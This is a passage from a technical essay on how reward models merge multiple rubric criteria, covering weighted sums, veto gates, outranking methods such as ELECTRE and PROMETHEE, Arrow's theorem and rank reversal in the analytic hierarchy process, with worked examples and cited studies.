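| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
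| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shortening the answers or changing the weights hardly helped, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. The data doesn't seem to be at fault either, since training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset raised its appropriateness to 66.3. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point restored appropriateness only by stopping it from learning.

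These results are stronger evidence against adding up separate verdicts than for vetoes. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version with partial credit for each group, so the paper doesn't claim that the all-or-nothing rule is better. No reward in the table brought appropriateness back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can earn reward, and its answers ran to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

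### Making a criterion essential

A stricter rule sets the whole reward to zero when a response fails something essential. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use such a gate to train models on questions about images. Their rubrics mark each criterion as essential or additional, and each gets a score sₖ from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = m × Σₖ wₖsₖ.

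The gate m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied, scoring at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise m is 1. A second gate sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response that meets every criterion except the safe dose would get 0 instead of 0.81.

Whether a response meets an "essential" criterion depends partly on the other candidates, though, because Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 become 0, 0.33 and 1, so the middle response fails even though its raw score is above the threshold. Raw scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 become 0, 0.17 and 0.5, so the best of three poor responses can pass. This provides a training signal even when every candidate does badly.

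Yu and colleagues tested the method on 15 benchmarks. With three training sets, the average scores were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on rewards based only on the outcome. Since the method also changes how the judge checks the criteria, these gains don't show how much the gate contributes.

A threshold rule can also select a compromise. Under the rule "kindness at least 5, then the highest accuracy", response A fails because its kindness is 4. Response B and the compromise response M both pass, and M wins because its accuracy is 7 and B's is 6, although no weighted sum could select M. The rule still fits on a single scale, because a reward equal to accuracy when kindness is at least 5 and zero otherwise gives A 0, B 6 and M 7.

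But kindness above 5 makes no difference under this rule, so M would beat a response with an accuracy of 6.9 and a kindness of 10, a result few doctors would accept. The rule also works only if a kindness of 5 means the same thing for every prompt. Bradley-Terry scores don't guarantee this because their zero point can differ between prompts, so a pass mark is safer on a yes-or-no criterion or a scale with described levels.

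### When a pass mark acts as a veto

A developer could instead keep the weighted sum and accept only responses whose total reaches a pass mark T. This gives a criterion a veto only if the best total a response can reach while failing that criterion stays below T. For yes-or-no criteria with a total weight of W, the best total without criterion k is W − wₖ. The condition is therefore

W − wₖ < T, or equivalently wₖ > W − T.

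The quantity W − T is how much a response can lose and still pass.

The bicarbonate rubric has a total weight of 5.3. If the pass mark is 80% of this, a response can lose up to 1.06 and still pass, so no single criterion has a veto. At 85% it can lose only about 0.8, so each essential criterion (weight 1.0) has a veto, as does the pitfall (0.9). But no pass mark can reject a response that omits the safe dose and accept one that omits both the calculation steps and the laboratory interpretation, because both responses score 4.3.

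Graded scores make the condition harder to meet. With equal weights and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a response that fails "kindness at least 5" can still average (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The pass mark must be above 7 to veto every such response, but a mark that high also rejects A, B and M. To accept M and veto every response with a kindness score of 4 or less, the developer would have to give kindness more than 75% of the weight.

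The Multidimensional Poverty Index has the same structure, as da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*. It counts people as poor if the weighted sum of their deprivations reaches a cut-off. Someone with a serious deprivation can therefore be counted as not poor if they do well on other indicators.

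### Votes instead of exchange rates

Outranking methods replace the total with a vote among the criteria. The French researcher Bernard Roy developed the best-known family, ELECTRE, starting in the late 1960s. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, describes the oldest version, ELECTRE I. To test whether response x is at least as good as response y, it first computes the concordance:

c(x, y) = weight of the criteria on which x scores at least as high as y / total weight.

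The method rejects the claim if this share is below a chosen concordance threshold s. Each criterion can also have a veto threshold, and the method rejects the claim if y leads x by more than that threshold on any criterion. Otherwise, x outranks y.

The method then runs the same tests with x and y swapped. If each outranks the other, they count as equally good. If neither does, they are incomparable in ELECTRE's sense, meaning the vote supports no conclusion about them.

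A wins on accuracy and B on kindness, so with equal weights c(A, B) and c(B, A) are both 0.5. If the concordance threshold is 0.6, neither outranks the other. If it is 0.5, each outranks the other, so they count as equally good. A veto threshold of 2 points on accuracy would then make A the winner, because B trails by 3. When the concordance threshold is 1, x outranks y only if it is at least as good on every criterion, which amounts to the rule that Pan and colleagues gave their judges.

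Each weight in ELECTRE is the number of votes a criterion gets, so it doesn't set how much extra accuracy makes up for a loss of kindness. Doubling every kindness score leaves the concordance unchanged, although a veto threshold on kindness would have to double too. Concordance therefore avoids the unit problem that affects weighted sums.

When there are only two criteria, a vote between them either ties or lets one decide everything. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) recommends outranking for problems with more than five criteria, up to about a dozen, which is a common size for a rubric. Its worked example has four equally weighted criteria.

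| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option 2 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

Option 1 has the higher average because its three small leads outweigh a large deficit. Raising Option 2's third score from 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the result, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

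Figueira and colleagues add two more thresholds. An option keeps a criterion's full vote if it trails by no more than 1 point, loses it if it trails by 2 or more, and keeps part of it in between. Option 2 trails by 1.2 on the first two criteria, so it keeps 80% of each vote. Its concordance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9, which the paper misprints as 0.8. Option 1's concordance is 0.75. Both values exceed the concordance threshold of 0.7, so the options count as equally good. But if the veto threshold is 3, Option 1's deficit of 3.1 on the last criterion stops it from outranking Option 2, and Option 2 wins. Raising the 7.3 to 7.5 would not change these results.

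ELECTRE III makes the veto gradual. Opposition from a criterion rises from 0 when an option trails by 2 points to 1 when it trails by 3. If Option 1 trailed by 2.8, the opposition would be 0.8. Because this exceeds the concordance of 0.75, the method lowers the credibility of "Option 1 is at least as good" to

0.75 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.6.

The vetoes protect against serious failures. Counting criteria alone would favor Option 1, three to one. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that rules based only on such counts let a country win most comparisons while doing very badly on one indicator.

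### Degrees of preference

*How to select and how to rank projects* (Brans, Vincke and Mareschal, 1986) introduced another outranking method, PROMETHEE. For each criterion, the decision-maker chooses a preference function that turns a lead of d points into a degree of preference between 0 and 1. The simplest of the paper's six types gives 1 for any lead. A linear function gives d/p up to a threshold p and 1 beyond it. The overall preference for x over y, written π(x, y), is the weighted average of these degrees.

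An option's leaving flow is the sum of how strongly it is preferred to each of the others, and its entering flow is the sum of how strongly each of them is preferred to it. The net flow is the leaving flow minus the entering flow. Suppose accuracy and kindness have equal weights, and preference on each rises linearly with an option's lead, reaching 1 at 3 points on accuracy and 2 points on kindness. Then π(A, B) = 0.5 × 3/3 = 0.5 and π(A, M) = 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33, so A's leaving flow is 0.83.

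| | Leaving flow | Entering flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Response B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Response M | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.17 |

PROMETHEE I ranks one option above another only if neither the leaving flow nor the entering flow favors the other option. A has a higher leaving flow than B, which counts for it, but also a higher entering flow, which counts against it, so the two are incomparable. M is also incomparable with both. PROMETHEE II ranks all the options by net flow, which puts A and B in a tie ahead of M. Brans and colleagues warn that the complete ranking loses information in this way.

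*Note on the PROMETHEE net flow computation* (Mareschal, 2015) shows that PROMETHEE II is a weighted sum when the preference functions are linear and their thresholds cover the full range of scores. Each criterion's weight is then divided by its threshold. In the example, the exchange rate is (0.5/2)/(0.5/3) = 1.5 points of accuracy per point of kindness, the rate at which A and B also tied under the ordinary weighted sum. If any lead, however small, counts fully, PROMETHEE II becomes the Borda method.

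PROMETHEE II also never puts M alone in first place, whatever the weights and preference functions. On kindness, M leads A by 1 point and trails B by 1, so the two cancel. On accuracy, M leads B by 1 and trails A by 2, and a larger gap never counts for less than a smaller one. M's net flow therefore can't be above zero. Net flows always add up to zero, so M can't have the highest one alone.

A search of preprints from 2024 onward found no reward model that uses ELECTRE, PROMETHEE or another outranking method. The closest match, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), adds up rubric scores weighted by coefficients fitted to ranked lists of responses. One likely reason is that training algorithms such as GRPO need a number for each response. Figueira and colleagues write that no outranking method yet convincingly gives each option a score, and they recommend a scoring method when one is needed.

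### When majorities form a cycle

A vote among criteria can also fail to produce any ranking. Suppose three responses have these scores on accuracy, kindness and brevity.

| | Accuracy | Kindness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Response Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Response Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

X beats Y on accuracy and kindness. Y beats Z on accuracy and brevity. Z beats X on kindness and brevity. If the majority of criteria decides each comparison, X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X.

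A single score per response can't represent this or any other cycle, because r(X) > r(Y) and r(Y) > r(Z) imply r(X) > r(Z). *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) makes this objection to ordinary reward models. A sum with equal weights gives all three responses 6 points, which hides the cycle. ELECTRE with equal weights and a concordance threshold of 0.6 reproduces the cycle, because each winner is ahead on two thirds of the criteria. Adding a veto threshold of 1 point on every criterion removes the cycle and leaves all three responses incomparable, because each winner trails by 2 points on the criterion it loses.

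The same pattern can arise among voters, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). Figueira and colleagues cite a calculation that the probability of a cycle is 50% with 25 voters and 11 candidates. Such calculations usually assume that every ranking is equally likely. Criteria for a good answer often agree with one another, so cycles should be less common among them.

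The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. His theorem applies here if each criterion is treated as a voter who ranks the responses. With at least two criteria and three responses, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if every criterion favors x over y, the overall ranking must too. Second, the overall order of x and y must depend only on how the criteria order those two. Third, no single criterion may always determine the overall ranking regardless of how the others rank the responses.

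Each method in this section and the last gives up at least one of these conditions. Majority voting gives up transitivity, and ELECTRE gives up both transitivity and completeness. Under a lexicographic rule, the first criterion decides every comparison in which it isn't tied. In PROMETHEE II, the order of two responses can depend on which other candidates are included. A pass mark uses the level of a score, which a ranking doesn't record.

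A weighted sum also uses information beyond rankings, because it relies on an exchange rate between the criteria. A developer who chooses not to set this rate must therefore accept some other drawback that Arrow's theorem identifies, or use another kind of information, such as a minimum acceptable score.

### Targets instead of weights

In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) look for a random mixture of options instead of a single best one. For one criterion, such a mixture was already known to exist in every case. It is called a von Neumann winner, and it is at least as likely to win as to lose against any alternative. In the cycle above, choosing X, Y and Z with equal probability gives a von Neumann winner. Against X, for example, the mixture ties when it draws X, loses when it draws Y and wins when it draws Z.

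With several criteria, a comparison gives a list of win rates, one for each criterion. Bhatia and colleagues have the decision-maker specify a target set of acceptable lists, such as "at least 40% on comfort and at least 40% on speed". The Blackwell winner is the mixture that comes closest to the target set in the worst case:

choose the mixture π that minimizes the largest distance, over all opponents π′, from the win rates of π against π′ to the target set.

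The name refers to the mathematician David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs. If some mixture stays in the target set against every opponent, the distance is zero. Otherwise the method finds the smallest unavoidable shortfall.

Target sets include weighted sums as a special case. For any weights, the set of win rates whose weighted average is at least 50% produces the same winners as adding the win rates with those weights. But Bhatia and colleagues prove that there are preferences and a target set with a unique Blackwell winner that no weights identify, because every weighted sum either picks something else or treats all mixtures as equally good.

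For the prognosis question, suppose everyone agrees which responses are more accurate and which are kinder, and the target is a win rate of at least 25% on both criteria, counting a tie as half a win. Sending A, the bluntest response, half the time and B, the vaguest, the other half meets this target. Against A, the mixture wins 25% of comparisons on accuracy and 75% on kindness. Against B, the figures are reversed. Always sending M doesn't meet the target, because M loses every accuracy comparison with A. The Blackwell winner is therefore the equal mixture of A and B.

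Randomizing makes more sense in Bhatia and colleagues' study. They simulated five driving policies, and fifty people compared every pair overall and on five criteria, including speed, predictability and collision risk. One policy won overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. The researchers also used two target sets, fixed in advance, to produce two mixtures of the policies. Each mixture picked a new policy every 18 time steps, so a ride could combine several styles. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred one mixture to the winning policy, but 71% preferred the winning policy to the other mixture.

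The successful mixture's result has a one-sided p-value of 0.03, but the researchers' hypothesis needed only one of the two mixtures to win, and correcting for two attempts would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The study is therefore modest evidence that a target set can improve on weights, and clearer evidence that the choice of target set matters. The number of comparisons needed to learn the winner from data also grows with the square of the number of options. This is manageable for five driving policies, but a language model can produce an enormous number of responses.

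### Choosing thresholds and training with them

Bouyssou writes that searching for the "true" threshold values makes little sense in outranking, because the method is a convention for organizing judgments that may be only partly formed. Analysts should therefore try a range of values and check whether the recommendation changes.

The thresholds can still come from people's answers. To set a veto on kindness, Bouyssou's procedure would start with two imaginary responses. The first is among the worst possible on kindness and the second is among the best, but the first is better on everything else. If a doctor would still call the first response at least as good overall, kindness needs no veto. If not, the analyst narrows the kindness gap until the doctor agrees that the first is at least as good, then sets the threshold slightly above that gap.

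Small errors in the thresholds often have little effect on the rankings. Brans and colleagues randomly changed the thresholds by up to 20% on 21 test problems. The new rankings had an average correlation with the original ones of 0.98 for PROMETHEE and 0.94 to 0.95 for ELECTRE III. But the rankings were less stable when the criteria disagreed more, and especially when score gaps were close to the thresholds. Reward models need a tradeoff rule most when criteria disagree, so these averages may overstate how stable their rankings would be.

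All-or-nothing rules can also remove the training signal. If every response in a GRPO group gets zero, the advantages are all zero. Suppose a model satisfies each of ten required criteria 80% of the time, independently. A response then satisfies all ten about 11% of the time, and in a group of eight responses, all eight fail about 40% of the time. With twenty criteria, this rises to about 91%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, about two thirds of the response groups had identical rewards when ProRubric put every criterion in a single group.

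A gate also makes some of the judge's mistakes more serious. After training, the reward model that Yu and colleagues used was right on 95.0% of individual criteria, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses. In a weighted sum, one wrong verdict changes the reward by that criterion's weight. If the gate depends on that verdict, the same mistake can remove the entire reward from a good response or let a dangerous one pass.

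## Writing the tradeoff into the criterion

A developer can write the tradeoff in words as part of the criterion c in r(x, y | c), such as "accuracy first, brevity only to break ties", instead of choosing weights or gates. The model then applies the rule and merges the values itself.

### A model trained on written principles

RewardAnything, the list model that Yu and colleagues released in June 2025, follows a written principle, which can be an instruction of this kind. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training. Four large language models scored each response from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principle. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking in which at least three of the four models supported the order of each pair. This produced about 4,000 training examples. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything from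 the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, using GRPO to teach it to reproduce these scores and rankings. It lost more reward for swapping two responses with very different scores than for swapping two with close scores.

The other 50 principles went into a benchmark called RABench. Ten language models wrote responses meant to follow each principle, the same four judges labeled the responses, and two people checked each ranking. The final set has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

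| Model | Pairs in the correct order on RABench (%) |
|---|---|
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0 to 71.4 |
| RewardAnything, trained and run without principles | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything, without written reasoning | 73.9 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 |

Principles clearly help, since removing them lowers performance by 14.5 points. GPT-4.1's score may be inflated because it was one of the four judges that supplied the labels.

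RABench measures whether a model follows a principle, not whether it applies a stated priority correctly. A typical principle, such as "a clear, well-organized information flow", involves no tradeoff. When a principle combines several demands, the benchmark treats as correct whichever weighting most of the four judges happened to apply. It also never reverses the priority between two criteria while keeping the responses fixed.

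Yu and colleagues did vary the priority in a smaller experiment. They used the hard pairs from the RM-Bench test set, in which a short correct response competes with a longer, better formatted but incorrect one. They tested five principles, from "length only" to "accuracy only". The model chose the correct response 82.5% of the time when told to consider only accuracy, and 81.6% when told to use length only to break ties in correctness. One response in each pair is wrong, so the tie-break should never apply and the two principles should give the same verdicts. The two rates are nearly equal, but a small, constant weight on length could produce the same result.

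Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that unclear priorities confuse the model. But that principle also described the worst responses as "short and concise", which fits the correct response in every hard pair. The model may have been following the principle when it preferred the incorrect response, which counts as an error in RM-Bench because the labels always mark the accurate response as better.

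### Letting the judge merge the rubric

A developer can also give a judge the whole rubric and ask for one number. This is called implicit merging, while explicit merging adds up separate verdicts. A judge can read the whole rubric at once without merging implicitly, as in the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, where it still returned one verdict per criterion.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a list of criteria, each with a label such as "essential" or "optional", and had it rate the response from 1 to 10. Training on this rating worked better overall than training on the explicit sum. Much of the benefit came from what the rubric contained. In tests on 1,000 medical conversations, models trained with different rewards scored as follows.

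| What the judge saw besides the question and response | Score of the trained model (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The judge's overall rating may have beaten the explicit sum because it could reflect how well a response met each criterion, while the sum counted only passes and fails. The advantage therefore doesn't show that the judge found a better exchange rate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar advantage for a single overall score using exactly the same criteria, but that comparison also changed both how the criteria were combined and whether partial success could count.

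### Principles that the model writes itself

A reward model might also write its own principles for judging responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, a DeepSeek paper. On two sets of response pairs, they compared judging without principles, with principles the model had written itself, and with a filtered set written by GPT-4o.

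| Accuracy (%) | No principles | Self-written | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles helped in only one of four cases, while filtered ones helped in all four. But the filter kept principles that had led GPT-4o to the known right answer. If the label favored an accurate response over a kind one, a principle stressing accuracy was more likely to be kept. In effect, the priority was set using the label, which isn't available for a new pair.

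Training made self-written principles more useful. The DeepSeek model writes principles, scores the responses, and earns a reward in training only if the best response gets the highest score. It averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks, and 67.5% without the principles. Running it 32 times and adding up the scores raised the average to 71.0%. Each run can use different principles, so the total can combine many tradeoffs, and no single set of written principles explains the result.

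### What words add to weights

An instruction for answering the patient's question about prognosis could read, "Give the figures plainly, soften them if the patient sounds frightened, and never leave out a treatment option." Under this instruction, the tradeoff between plainness and gentleness depends on the patient, and an answer that leaves out a treatment option fails regardless of its other qualities. A weighted sum would need different weights for each kind of patient and a separate rule to reject answers that omit an option.

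Numerical weights can also be wrong, even when people write them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in human-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of the 48 rubrics it could score, the weights tended to be higher for criteria the panel rated less necessary. A judge that understands the task might notice this, but a formula would apply the weights anyway.

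Weights can depend on context and still be visible, though. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to judge, for each prompt, which of each pair of criteria matters more. The model compares each pair in both orders, and if the results disagree, the two criteria count as equal. The method enters these judgments in a table using a fixed ratio α and calculates the weights from it, much like the analytic hierarchy process. For example, if α is 2, accuracy beats both kindness and brevity, and those two tie, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Anyone can read these weights, but the model determines only which criterion matters more, and the designer sets how much more through α.

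When a judge merges the criteria internally, nobody can see the rate at which it trades one against another. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording, its formatting and the requested form of output can affect the scores, and some of those effects may be unintended changes in the tradeoff.

Judges also differ in the tradeoff rates they apply. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) had 21 language-model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, overall and on 87 attributes. Excluding two judges with a strong position bias, judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful.

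The researchers then estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's overall choices. The weights were stable within a judge but differed between judges, and the average correlation between judges' weights was about 0.6. Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. Some disagreement came from how judges assessed the attributes themselves. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct only 66.0% of the time. Still, a developer who switches judges and keeps the same rubric may be changing how the attributes are traded off without knowing it.

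### Testing a stated priority

To test whether a model applies the rate in its instructions, a researcher can vary the two values independently and look for combinations that the model scores equally.

A tester can start with Response B, which scores 6 on both accuracy and kindness, and write an alternative that is 2 points less kind. The tester then makes the alternative gradually more accurate until the judge picks each response half the time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses a similar method, finding the point between two options where the log-odds of choosing one over a third option cross zero. People, or a separate judge for each criterion, should confirm that each edit changed only the intended quality. Otherwise, a misjudged level of kindness could look like a wrong exchange rate.

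Then change only the stated priority and repeat. If the judge uses a weighted sum with one-point units, the results should be as follows.

| Stated priority | Accuracy gain that offsets losing 2 points of kindness | Gain that offsets losing 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equally important | 2 | 4 |
| Accuracy twice as important | 1 | 2 |
| Kindness twice as important | 4 | 8 |
| Kindness only to break ties | Any gain | Any gain |

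"Twice as important" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units, but comparing the rows avoids this problem. A judge that needs 3 points of accuracy under "equally important" should need 1.5 when accuracy is twice as important and 6 when kindness is. If the figure hardly changes, the judge is using its own rate regardless of the instruction.

If the judge uses kindness only to break ties, it should choose the more accurate response whenever accuracy differs, no matter how much kinder the other response is. If it instead gives kindness a small weight, a larger kindness gap will take a larger accuracy gap to outweigh it. RewardAnything's results on hard pairs can't distinguish these cases because they don't vary the two gaps separately.

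Real instructions tend to be looser, which can make them impossible to follow with a single score. One of the RewardAnything principles puts length first and considers correctness only if the responses are "the same or very similar in length". Suppose a doctor similarly puts accuracy first and lets kindness decide when accuracy is about the same, meaning within 2 points. Response A scores 9 on accuracy and 4 on kindness, M scores 7 and 5, and B scores 6 and 6. M beats A and B beats M, because in each pair accuracy is about the same and the winner is kinder. But A beats B, because A is 3 points more accurate. These preferences form a cycle, so any model that gives each response one score must violate the instruction for at least one pair. Fixed bands, such as treating all accuracy scores from 7 to 9 as equal, would avoid the cycle.

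Asking the model for its exchange rate is a poor substitute for measuring it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gives models a description of a user and has them estimate the most that user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between two offers. Suppose the user would pay $30 for an item that costs $20, and $50 for one that costs $35. The second is the better deal by $5, so its price should have to rise by $5. As the title indicates, the models' answers aren't consistent in this way.

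Cao and colleagues come close to the full test. They estimated four judges' weights before and after adding a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels. They compared the judges' weights with weights fitted directly to the labels, on a scale where 100 means the relative weights are the same.

| Judge | Agreement with the labels (%) | Similarity to the labels' weights | Choices predicted by a weighted sum (%) |
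|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 → 66.8 | 58.9 → 54.2 | 77.1 → 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 → 68.1 | 60.5 → 74.3 | 80.2 → 76.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 → 73.3 | 51.2 → 71.5 | 84.6 → 82.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 → 68.1 | 69.9 → 71.9 | 79.4 → 76.2 |

The rubric improved every judge's agreement with the labels, but the smallest judge's weights moved away from the target. All four judges became harder to describe with a weighted sum of their original attribute judgments. They may have started to weigh attributes differently from case to case, which is the main reason to use words, or the rubric may have changed how they judged each attribute. The rubric named the six criteria but didn't specify how important each one was, so the experiment doesn't show whether calling a criterion "twice as important" would have doubled its weight.

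Fitting the weights directly gave more control. With the same six attributes, this method matched the labels more often than the rubric did for three judges and almost exactly as often for the fourth. But it needs labeled examples, which a rubric can work without.

### People's stated priorities

Even a model that followed a written criterion perfectly would depend on people describing their own tradeoffs accurately. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined data from 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities in AI responses and then scored 29,347 responses. People who rated a quality as relatively important tended to prefer models that other participants had found strong on it, but they didn't favor responses that scored higher on a text-based measure of that quality.

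Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. Their priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this, though brevity wasn't one of the seven. For a developer, "keep it under 100 words unless the user asks for more" is probably a safer instruction than "value concision".

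Some preferences may be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well stated criteria can predict people's choices. Their data covers 42 tasks in seven fields, such as predicting which stories readers upvote or which papers win prizes. For each task, they searched automatically for criteria that predicted the outcome, had programs or language models score the texts on those criteria, and trained a model to combine the scores. They compared this model with one that also read the texts.

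Both models get a score called AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

(AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC with full text − 0.5).

For upvotes on Reddit stories, this share was (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%. It was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, fiction and peer review.

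Going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC for stories from 0.607 to 0.665, but the researchers estimate that adding more would raise it no further than 0.668. Other ways of combining the scores made no difference, so better weights wouldn't close the gap. But the combining model saw only the criterion scores. If readers accept a slow plot in some kinds of story and no criterion records the kind of story, the model would miss that tradeoff, which would then also look like a preference nobody can state.

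Spangher and colleagues tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of posting, but they don't claim that the whole gap is tacit knowledge (what people know but can't explain). Most of the outcomes reflect groups of people, and the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment. So one doctor's preferences about replies to patients might be easier to write down than the taste of thousands of readers.

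The part of the preference that the stated criteria miss affects which text wins. When the researchers used the models to pick the paper that would be cited more, the full-text model's success rate was 17 percentage points higher than the criteria model's. Where the two models disagreed, the full-text model was right 4.4 times as often. The researchers also had both models rank AI-written responses to the same prompts, along with some human ones. The full-text model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile by the stated criteria, while the criteria model's was at only about the 60th percentile by the full-text model. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore seems to lose more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full-text model loses of the stated criteria, although the researchers haven't yet tested this by training a model on either model's judgments.

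## When a losing candidate changes the winner

Rank reversals, in which adding a third response worse than two others changes the order of those two, occur under several standard ways of merging criteria and with some language-model judges. A doctor who prefers Response A to Response B might reverse that order on learning that the patient is frightened, but it would be strange to reverse it because a colleague had drafted and discarded a third reply worse than both.

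*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the economist Amartya Sen's condition alpha. Under this condition, adding an option to a set can change the winner only if the new option itself wins.

A reward model that gives each response its own fixed score always meets this condition. If A scores highest and C joins the set, either A or C must then score highest.

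The reverse also holds for any rule that picks exactly one winner from every set. Suppose such a rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. It must also pick a winner from all three, say A. But C wins when only A and C are present, so adding B turns A from a loser into the winner, which violates condition alpha. Picking B or C from the three violates it in the same way. A rule that always meets the condition therefore has no cycles, and it picks winners as if it had ranked every response on a single scale.

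### The analytic hierarchy process

In MCDA, the argument over rank reversal began with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), Thomas Saaty's method for comparing options in pairs. The original version of AHP turns the comparisons on each criterion into shares that add up to 1, then takes their weighted sum. In 1983, Belton and Gear published an example in which adding a copy of the preferred option changed the ranking.

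In the prognosis example, Response A scores 9 on accuracy and 4 on kindness, and Response B scores 6 on both. Accuracy has a weight of 0.51 here, and kindness 0.49. With only these two responses, A's share of the total score is 9/15 for accuracy and 4/10 for kindness. Adding a second copy of A lowers each copy's shares to 9/24 and 4/14.

| AHP score | Response A | Response B | Copy of A |
|---|---|---|---|
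| Two responses | 0.502 | 0.498 | – |
| Three responses | 0.331 | 0.338 | 0.331 |

A wins at first, but B wins after the copy is added. The copy raises the total for accuracy by 60% and the total for kindness by 40%, so a point of accuracy loses more of its value than a point of kindness does. The exchange rate rises from 1.44 to 1.65 points of accuracy per point of kindness, passing 1.5, the rate at which A and B tie.

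In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called the method's rankings arbitrary. The paper mainly objected to the assumption that the weights at the top of the hierarchy can be set independently of the numbers below them. In the example, the weight of 0.51 is the value of the candidates' total accuracy. Adding the copy changes that total, so keeping the weight at 0.51 changes what it means.

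This suggests adjusting the weights when a new option changes the scale. Peng, Liu and colleagues, in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe Belton and Gear's own version of AHP, which does this and gives the best option on each criterion a score of 1. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, also avoid reversals by linking the weights to the normalization.

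Both parts of the repair are necessary. With the best score on each criterion set to 1 and the weights above, A beats B by 0.837 to 0.830. Adding a response that scores 10 on accuracy and 0 on kindness raises the top accuracy score from 9 to 10. The new response loses with a total of only 0.510, but B now beats A by 0.796 to 0.786. Multiplying the accuracy weight by 10/9 keeps the value of each accuracy point the same, so A stays ahead.

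Multiplying criterion scores instead of adding them also solves this problem. Dividing all the accuracy scores by the same number divides every response's product by that number, so the ranking can't change.

### Saaty's defense

Saaty argues in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* that it isn't always right to preserve the ranking of existing options when a new one is added. People with enough experience can rate each option against standards they already have, so a new option doesn't change the existing ratings. People without such standards have to compare the options with one another, and a new option can reasonably change how they rank the others.

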